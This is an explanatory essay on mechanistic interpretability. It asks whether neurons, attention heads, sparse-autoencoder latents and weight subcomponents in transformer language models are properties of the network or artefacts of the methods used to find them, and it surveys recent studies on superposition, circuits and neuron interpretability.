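# Are the building blocks found in neural networks properties of the network or of the method used to find them?

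## What is a primitive, and what would make it the network's own?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well, but nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, so researchers have to work out what the numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering in three stages: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them.

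The first stage, identifying a network's parts, is already a problem because the parts are not marked. A decomposition is a rule or trained procedure that splits a network into units. A primitive is a basic unit from which researchers hope to build explanations of many different behaviours. The several decompositions in use return different units for the same network, and it is an open question whether any of those units exist independently of the method that returned them.

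### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes on a given input, so they differ from text to text.

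At each token position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this stream as a communication channel. A layer reads from it by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to it by adding its output. The layers alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks.

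Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs are added together. To determine where to read, a head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at every position up to and including it. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more weight that position gets. Separate value and output matrices determine what the head copies. The head multiplies the stream at each position by the value matrix, averages the results using these weights, multiplies the average by the output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at the current position.

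An MLP block works on one position at a time. It maps the stream into a hidden layer that is typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function there and maps the result back. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, taken just after the nonlinear function (or after gating, where a second set of numbers multiplies the coordinates).

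A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Networks may nonetheless represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength *t*, projecting onto its direction gives *t* and projecting onto either of the others gives −*t*/2, which a ReLU turns into zero. Two coordinates are therefore enough to recover any one of the three features without error. But if all three are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as for an empty input. Superposition works when features are rare enough that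 they seldom occur together. It is also one reason a single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated properties.

To find out what a part contributes, researchers ablate it by overwriting its output, usually with zeros or its average value, and measure what changes. Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so the damage needs to be compared with a baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each ablation with removing a random set of parts, matched in number and type.

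### What researchers want primitives for

The case for primitives is largely that a few parts could explain how a model does many tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that if a model handled every task differently, explaining each one would be no more useful than having the model itself. They hoped instead to find a fairly small set of general-purpose parts that the model reuses across tasks.

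The best-known candidate is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers. When a token A appears for a second time in a text, an induction head attends to the token B that followed the first A, and so raises the probability of B. For example, if "The cat sat on the mat" is followed by "The cat", it promotes "sat". This depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies some information about the preceding token into each position. The induction head can then attend to a position whose preceding token matches the current one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that these are ordinary heads that acquire the behaviour in ordinary training. Researchers find them by feeding a model the same random string of tokens twice and measuring how strongly each head attends to the correct position in the first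 copy.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made the larger claim that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Ablations give this claim some support. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task and badly hurt a 3-billion-parameter model, while zeroing the same number of other heads did little. But the ability is not confined to a few heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating only the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of what the models gained from repetition in the text.

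There is also evidence of reuse across tasks. Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, a small older language model, on two tasks: naming the person who receives something in a sentence with two names, and giving the colour of an object from a short list. Their comparison of the most important heads covered 32, of which 25 (78%) served both tasks. These included induction heads, which helped detect in both tasks that a word had occurred before.

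Li and Subramani's results make that finding harder to interpret. They looked for circuits, meaning the sets of parts responsible for a behaviour, in five models on six tasks, using parts of two sizes. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of the parts that mattered on one example belonged to a common core for the task. But the core was hardly specific to the task, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. When the parts were single neurons, the common core covered a median of 3.9%, and the circuits were specific to their tasks. So the same models seem to run on general-purpose parts or on specialised ones, depending on the size of the part.

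Those figures come from one method of scoring how much each part matters. A second method gave a gap of 5.4 points and picked out different parts. In this comparison, the choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

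### Four ways to split the same network

Attention heads are the coarsest of the four units. They are part of the architecture. The model's designer chooses how many each layer has, and anyone with the weights can list them. Li and Subramani's models each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined. The induction head has a function that can be described in one sentence, but that doesn't mean every head does. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that heads can be polysemantic as well.

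Neurons also come with the architecture, in far greater numbers, from 229,376 to 350,208 in the same group of models. Early interpretability research concentrated on them, partly by analogy with the neuron doctrine in biology, which treats the single nerve cell as the unit of the nervous system. Polysemantic neurons undermined this analogy because they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation even though they are easy to identify.

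Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to get around polysemantic neurons. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler letters is:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

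Here x is an activation vector from a chosen place in the model, often the residual stream. The first line is the encoder, which multiplies x by a learned matrix E, adds a bias b and applies a function σ whose outputs are mostly zero and never negative. Each entry of f(x) measures how strongly one unit, or latent, is active. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is one latent's direction, and x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's strength, plus a constant c.

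Training minimizes a loss whose first term is the reconstruction error and whose second is a penalty S for using many latents, weighted by λ. In the original version, S is the sum of the strengths in f(x), and the columns of D must have length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. A later variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest latents on each input. Some variants add a third term to revive latents that have stopped firing. The researcher chooses λ or *k*, as well as the dictionary size (the number of latents).

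Finally, parameter subcomponents are pieces of the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write a weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming vector with v and outputs u scaled by the result. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition, and one piece can span several heads. A training procedure searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few of them mattering on any one input.

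Heads and neurons need no fitting, but latents and subcomponents come from a second training run, with its own random starting point, data, and settings that someone had to choose.

Many papers call SAE latents "features", which makes it easy to confuse the two. A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, while a latent is an item in a fitted dictionary, with a direction and a rule for when it is active. That a given latent corresponds to a feature is a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features, since many of the latents probably overlap. The hypothesis is awkward to test because the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, as Sharkey and colleagues concede.

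### One vector, two descriptions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and produces the activation (1,1). We can describe this activation as two active units, one along each axis, both with strength 1, or as a single active unit along the diagonal with strength √2. Both descriptions rebuild the vector exactly, so we can't choose between them from the vector alone.

An SAE's loss does favour the diagonal description. If the penalty is the sum of the activation strengths, it is 2 for the two-axis description and √2, or about 1.41, for the diagonal. If the penalty is the number of active units, it is 2 for the two-axis description and 1 for the diagonal.

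More data does not necessarily help. Suppose the first coordinate stands for "blue" and the second for "square", and one input in five is a blue square, (1,1), while the rest are either blue or square but not both. Two latents, one per axis, reconstruct every input perfectly with an average of 1.2 latents active. Adding a third latent along the diagonal lowers the average to 1.0, and reconstruction stays perfect. A dictionary with spare latents will therefore tend to learn a "blue square" latent, even if the network treats colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues make the same point with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can cover these, one for each colour and each shape, but nine latents, one for each combination, give a sparser code.

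Weights have the same ambiguity. The two-by-two identity matrix can be written as a sum of two rank-one matrices, one for each axis, or equally well as a sum of two rank-one matrices along the diagonals (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2.

Only other parts of the network could break the tie. If a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), it outputs 1 at (1,1) and 0 at (1,0) and (0,1), so the network responds to the combination itself. If every later neuron instead takes input from only x₁ or only x₂, the diagonal has no separate role in the network, however sparse a description it gives.

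### Canonical units, and five tests for a single unit

Leask and colleagues state the strongest version of the hope precisely. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no necessary feature is missing), and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). In the plane, the diagonal alone is not complete, because it cannot rebuild (1,0). The two axes plus the diagonal are not atomic if the diagonal is only blue plus square. The two axes are unique only if something rules out the pair of diagonals.

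Their own experiments are evidence against SAE latents being canonical units, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Bushnaq and colleagues express a similar doubt in a footnote. They describe the properties that would make a set of weight components a strong candidate for a network's true mechanisms, but add that this assumes networks larger than toy models have such mechanisms.

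Canonicity applies to a whole set of units. A more modest question is whether a single unit belongs to the network or the method put it there. The field has no agreed standard for answering this. Shi and colleagues come nearest, with six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. The next four are that a specified kind of decoder reads the feature accurately, that a method has recovered its actual direction, that a reconstruction can stand in for the original activations, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour along the expected route. The highest is that the account predicts the results of interventions not used to fit it. Meeting one level does not necessarily mean meeting another. For example, a decoder can read a feature's value accurately while the feature's direction remains unidentified.

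Their scale grades what a result establishes about a feature. Five working questions help assess whether a *unit* is independent of the method, which is a slightly different matter.

Many settings of the weights compute exactly the same outputs, so one test of whether a unit is the network's own is whether it stays the same across those settings. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the network's behaviour. Each coordinate of the stream then carries something different, so single coordinates fail the test. Inside an attention head, one can also multiply the value matrix by any invertible matrix and undo this in the output matrix. This changes the individual value coordinates but not the head's overall rule for what it copies.

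This first test concerns what the function requires, but training can leave structure in a network that the function doesn't need. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the coordinates of the residual stream are special in practice, although in theory they shouldn't be. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. A unit that fails the rewriting test may therefore still reflect how a particular network was trained.

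One test of a unit is whether it reappears when either the SAE or the network is trained again. Fitting a second SAE to the same network from a new seed, the number that fixes the random starting point, tests the method, because the network has not changed. Retraining the network tests whether learning tends to produce the unit, and a unit that doesn't reappear could still be a genuine part of the first network. Heads and neurons pass the first test automatically because they are not fitted, so passing it doesn't count in their favor.

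A third question is whether the unit persists when the dictionary size or the data change. Both are choices made in fitting the SAE, and changing them does not change the network. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which SAEs fitted to general pretraining text mostly lacked good latents for a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs fitted to chat-formatted text had them. The first group of SAEs may have seen too few refusals to learn from. That could explain a missing latent even if the network has the corresponding unit, but it would not explain a latent whose meaning shifts when the dictionary grows.

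Randomised controls address a different worry, that a method would find impressive units almost anywhere. Researchers apply the same procedure to a network with random weights, or replace the learned directions with random ones, and check whether the unit still appears. These controls are useful because people are good at seeing themes in lists of sentences. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators found patterns about as often in the sentences that scored highest along random directions as in those that scored highest on the model's own coordinates. The fact that a unit makes sense to a reader therefore doesn't, by itself, distinguish it from a random direction.

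The last question is whether the network's computation uses the unit. Information can be present in an activation without anything later depending on it, so being able to read a feature off an activation does not show that the network uses it. The usual test is ablation, but its results can be ambiguous. In the plane, deleting both axis units from (1,1) leaves (0,0), and so does deleting the diagonal unit. The output changes in the same way under either description, which shows that the network uses something there but not how it divides into units. A small effect is also hard to interpret. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Large reduced the model's gain from repetition by only 3.6%, probably because other heads compensated. Better evidence comes from predicting how later layers will respond to a change in one unit, on inputs where the rival descriptions disagree, and then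 making the change.

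## Are neurons the natural units because the architecture defines them?

The best reason to treat neurons as a network's own units is the way an MLP block computes. Its output is a sum with one term for each neuron. In a block that uses ReLU, and leaving out constants, the sum is

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ, where aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x)

Neuron i takes a vector x from the residual stream through its input weights wᵢ and produces an activation aᵢ. Its column in the down-projection, the matrix that maps the hidden layer back to the stream, is dᵢ. The neuron adds aᵢdᵢ to the stream, so it can only add a multiple of dᵢ, whatever the input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a fixed direction added to the stream with a strength that depends on the context.

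ReLU acts on each coordinate of the hidden layer separately, which ties the computation to the neuron axes. For example, ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In general, no adjustment to the matrices on either side of the ReLU can make up for the rotation on every input. When a network's own operations single out certain axes in this way, researchers call those axes a privileged basis.

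Reordering a network's neurons, along with their weights, changes only their labels and leaves the function intact. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c also preserves the function, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). A negative factor doesn't work, because ReLU(3) is 3 but ReLU(−3) is 0 rather than −3.

The Llama and Qwen models in the experiments below have gated neurons, with aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x), where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. We can multiply uᵢ by any nonzero number, including −1, and divide dᵢ by the same number without changing the network's output. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore a convention, but this rescaling does not change the neuron's axis.

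Neurons pass the rewriting test, but single coordinates of the residual stream fail it because, in theory, nothing in the network treats them separately. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that these coordinates are nevertheless special in practice. It ruled out two obvious alternatives to the Adam training algorithm as the cause: layer normalization, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

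Neurons are specific to a particular network, and the function it computes does not determine them. For example, replacing a neuron with two copies of itself, each with its outgoing weights halved, makes the network slightly wider but leaves its outputs exactly the same. A privileged basis also only encourages features to line up with neurons during training, so a neuron can still respond to several unrelated things.

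### The case against neurons before 2025

Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In the standard example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Two broader surveys from 2023 were no more encouraging. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay that reopened the question, describes both. In a one-layer language model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that explained neurons automatically found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

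Superposition is one explanation for why a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. If a network spreads each feature over several neurons, the inputs that activate any one neuron will seem close to arbitrary, and researchers have to undo the mixing, for example with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), before they can study the features.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give two more reasons why the field moved away from neurons. The way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, which made it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons.

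An earlier result had hinted that polysemanticity depends partly on design. When Anthropic researchers changed the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the work. The new function may also have made some other features harder to find, so the gain is difficult to interpret.

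### Small circuits made of neurons

A polysemantic neuron could still be a good unit for building explanations if only a few neurons matter for any one behaviour. Most researchers doubted this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with a standard benchmark for subject-verb agreement. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". Each sentence is paired with a version in which the subject's number is switched. There are four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs each for finding a circuit and 40 held-out pairs for testing it.

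The researchers scored every unit for its effect on the choice of verb, kept the units with the highest scores as the circuit and set all the others to their average values. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. Faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit removed and everything else left in, and should come out at 0.

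They compared neurons with several alternatives, including latents from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model. The SAEs they used have eight times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. They also tested the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which earlier work had used as its "neuron" baseline. Circuits made of true neurons, whose activations are taken before the down-projection, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

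Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because only neuron activations form a privileged basis. The sum at the start of this section makes that plausible: each output coordinate mixes contributions from every active neuron, so keeping one neuron's effect means keeping many coordinates. Neurons may have looked like poor units in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured output coordinates instead of neuron activations.

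A change in the scoring method closed the smaller gap that remained between neurons and SAE latents. Integrated Gradients, the usual method, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original, and averages how sensitive the output is to that activation at each step. It needed ten backward passes through the network here, and it can be noisy in deep models.

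RelP treats the attention weights, the normalization factors and part of the SiLU function as constants, fixed at their values on the current input, so that most of the network becomes linear. But a gated neuron still multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If f(x) = x², then x times the slope is 2x², which counts the output twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. These approximations affect only the scores, since Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

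With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also remained competitive with SAE latents in two Gemma 2 models, and they avoid some practical problems with SAEs. SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, so their circuits need an error term, and their latents suffer from splitting and absorption. But the finding that neurons are as sparse as latents depended on the scoring method, much as Li and Subramani's circuits did. And if two decompositions of the same model both give small circuits that work, we can't use sparsity to decide which one belongs to the model.

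In their second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied what individual neurons do. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Earlier work had traced these steps in another model, using units from a separately trained dictionary. The group found 257 neurons with high scores on this question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful, and these fell into the same six groups as in the earlier work, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

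They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Five of the six groups, all except the one labelled "state", changed the model's top answer. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that some neurons have a specific causal role, but weaker evidence about the other 234 in the Texas circuit, because the 23 were chosen for having descriptions that made sense. Important neurons in the agreement task can also be odd. The neuron with the highest score at the subject noun activates negatively on English plural subjects, such as "they", and positively, though less cleanly, on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to".

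### Does a neuron have one job?

Cammarata's essay makes a much broader claim, that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the older view. When he retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things.

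His preliminary estimate for language models, based on Qwen3-32B, is that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks much of what looks like polysemanticity is growth by association. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

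This estimate counts poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. One can argue for counting this way because the two signs push the stream in opposite directions. But the architecture's unit is the whole neuron, and 90% of poles is not the same as 90% of neurons. Cammarata himself says the figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one regards as a single thing.

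*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two researchers' doubts about the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The summary also gives Cammarata's new interpretation of the most famous polysemantic neuron, which is that it responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Whether the neuron then has a single function depends on whether "V shape" or "cat" is the right level of description.

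In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's more technical follow-up to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A router in this kind of model sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

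They also tested the descriptions by using them to make predictions, a stricter test than a reader's impression. Given only a neuron's written description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. These results apply mainly to strong activations, where the neurons have most of their influence.

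*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the sparsity result holds elsewhere. It measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep on each token to stop the loss rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number grows from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of these neurons had a clear function, an explanation of a single prediction would be very long.

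According to the same reply, one problem with mixture-of-experts models is that their neurons look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. Nobody has yet run this control on the model that Goodfire studied.

Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they output. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" in text about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output therefore has a single meaning, even though two unrelated subjects activate it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons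 behind a fact generally stand for concepts related to it. These last two findings partly answer the two other old objections.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes a theoretical argument on the same side. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She also notes that the weight decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. This finding supports her view only if the number of subcomponents reflects the network and not the procedure that found them.

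So neurons now look far easier to interpret than they did in 2023. But researchers who agree on where a neuron is can still disagree about how many functions it has, because the architecture doesn't determine whether to look at its inputs or its outputs, whether to separate its positive and negative activations, or how weak an activation to count.

### Which neurons make up a mechanism?

Explanations usually involve groups of neurons. In an experiment described in Goodfire's essay, Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When researchers removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91.

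Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. Earlier work had shown that explanations of toy networks need not be unique, and he wanted to know whether the same is true of neuron groups in real language models. He selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, rather than testing Goodfire's 18, and measured all 4,096 subsets of each group, changing activations only at the last token of the question.

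His first study gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions and new ones. By the usual standards, the selected neurons counted as a mechanism for recalling capitals.

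Yavuz then replaced the same activations with their values from other questions about capitals (resampling), and the model's preference barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question. A typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. Setting the neurons to zero had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs to answer, and there was no sign that they carried anything specific to Paris or Stockholm. Comparing the group with random neurons could not have shown this.

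The second study used two-step questions like the Lion King riddle, which requires knowing that the film's main character is Simba and that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with the values they took when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred the intermediate name, Simba, to the correct one.

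| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

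These groups did depend on the content of the question, since they had much weaker effects when Yavuz applied them to other two-step questions. But part of the effect was just disruption, because activations from an unrelated question also substantially lowered the preference for the correct answer.

The separate subsets in the last row need not be rival mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the model's preference by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it starts at 3.5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The two cases differ only in the model's initial preference.

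Yavuz's data are consistent with this. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions on which the model was less confident, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. He chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is exploratory. The models are also small, and he identified the separate subsets from the models' scores without checking the text they would write.

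Even so, a group of neurons depends more on the researcher's choices than a single neuron does. The architecture defines the individual neurons, but to identify which of them make up the mechanism behind "Scar", a researcher must also decide which neurons to consider, what to replace their activations with, and how large a change counts. In Yavuz's capital-city study, changing only the replacement value made the mechanism disappear.

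## Is an attention head one unit?

The architecture clearly defines an attention head, but it is less obvious that a head is one unit. A neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream, whereas a head selects which earlier positions to read, and what it copies from them can vary along many directions, up to 128 independent ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

### One head, step by step

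Suppose a head is working at a position whose stream vector is x′, and x is the vector at an earlier position. With query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K, the dot product of query and key is

score = (W_Q x′) · (W_K x) = x′ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x

Models also divide the score by a constant, which makes no difference here. A softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12.

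With weights a₁, a₂ and so on, value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O, the head adds this to the stream:

output = a₁ W_O W_V x₁ + a₂ W_O W_V x₂ + …

So the four matrices matter only in pairs. W_QᵀW_K determines where the head reads, and W_O W_V determines what it copies.

This leaves a lot of freedom in the separate matrices. Take any invertible matrix R, and write R⁻ᵀ for the transpose of its inverse. If we replace W_Q by R W_Q and W_K by R⁻ᵀ W_K, the product becomes

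(R W_Q)ᵀ (R⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ Rᵀ R⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

because Rᵀ and R⁻ᵀ cancel. Every score stays the same on every input. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) extends the result to heads with bias terms, as long as the biases change along with the matrices. R can mix the query coordinates in any way, so there is no fact about what the seventeenth query dimension of a head represents. Single query dimensions fail the rewriting test, and the head's product matrices pass it.

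Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys that point in nearly the same direction as others. Two settings of the weights can compute exactly the same function and still lead the method to discard different keys. The paper proposes comparing two keys by how much swapping them would change the attention scores, which is the same for both settings.

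Many current models narrow the choice of R by using rotary position encoding. This groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score then depends on the distance τ between the two positions:

score = x′ᵀ W_Qᵀ P(τ) W_K x

where P(τ) performs the rotations for that distance. R now has to leave the scores unchanged at every distance. Yao and colleagues show that, if the rates all differ, R can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 128 query dimensions, the number of free choices drops from 16,384 to 128. The pairs are therefore no longer arbitrary, although the two coordinates within a pair still are. The lengths of keys and the angles between them also remain arbitrary, since each pair can have its own scale.

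Each attention head has its own softmax, which distinguishes it from other heads much as the ReLU distinguishes neuron axes from other directions. Suppose two heads score the same two positions, the first giving 2 and 0 and the second giving 0 and 0. The first head's weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the second's are equal. If we shift half of the first head's score to the second, both heads give 1 and 0, and each position's total score stays the same. But both heads now have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output changes.

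The function a network computes still doesn't determine how many heads it has. We could split a head into two that each use its query and key matrices and half of its value dimensions, without changing the output. The boundary between heads is also less clear in models that use grouped-query attention. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that several heads in these models share one set of keys and values, so a change to the value coordinates has to apply to the whole group.

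### Heads with several jobs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, counted how many heads in GPT-2 Small have a single role. They concatenated the outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the output matrix is applied, and trained an SAE on the resulting vector. Each latent's direction then divides into one slice per head, and the norm of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the latent.

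For each of the model's 144 heads, they inspected the ten latents with the largest share from that head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles.

This count relies on human judgement about which latents are related, and on the latents being sensible units, so the group checked one head without using the SAE. The latents suggested that head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10) both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". On test sets for each task, ablating 10.2 did more damage than ablating any other head in its layer. This confirms that one head has two roles, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 90%.

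Even heads with the same label can behave differently. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5.5 responds to a single repeated token, while head 5.1 responds mostly to repeated sequences of two or more tokens. When the researchers took real examples of longer repeats and changed the earlier of the two matching tokens, 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43.

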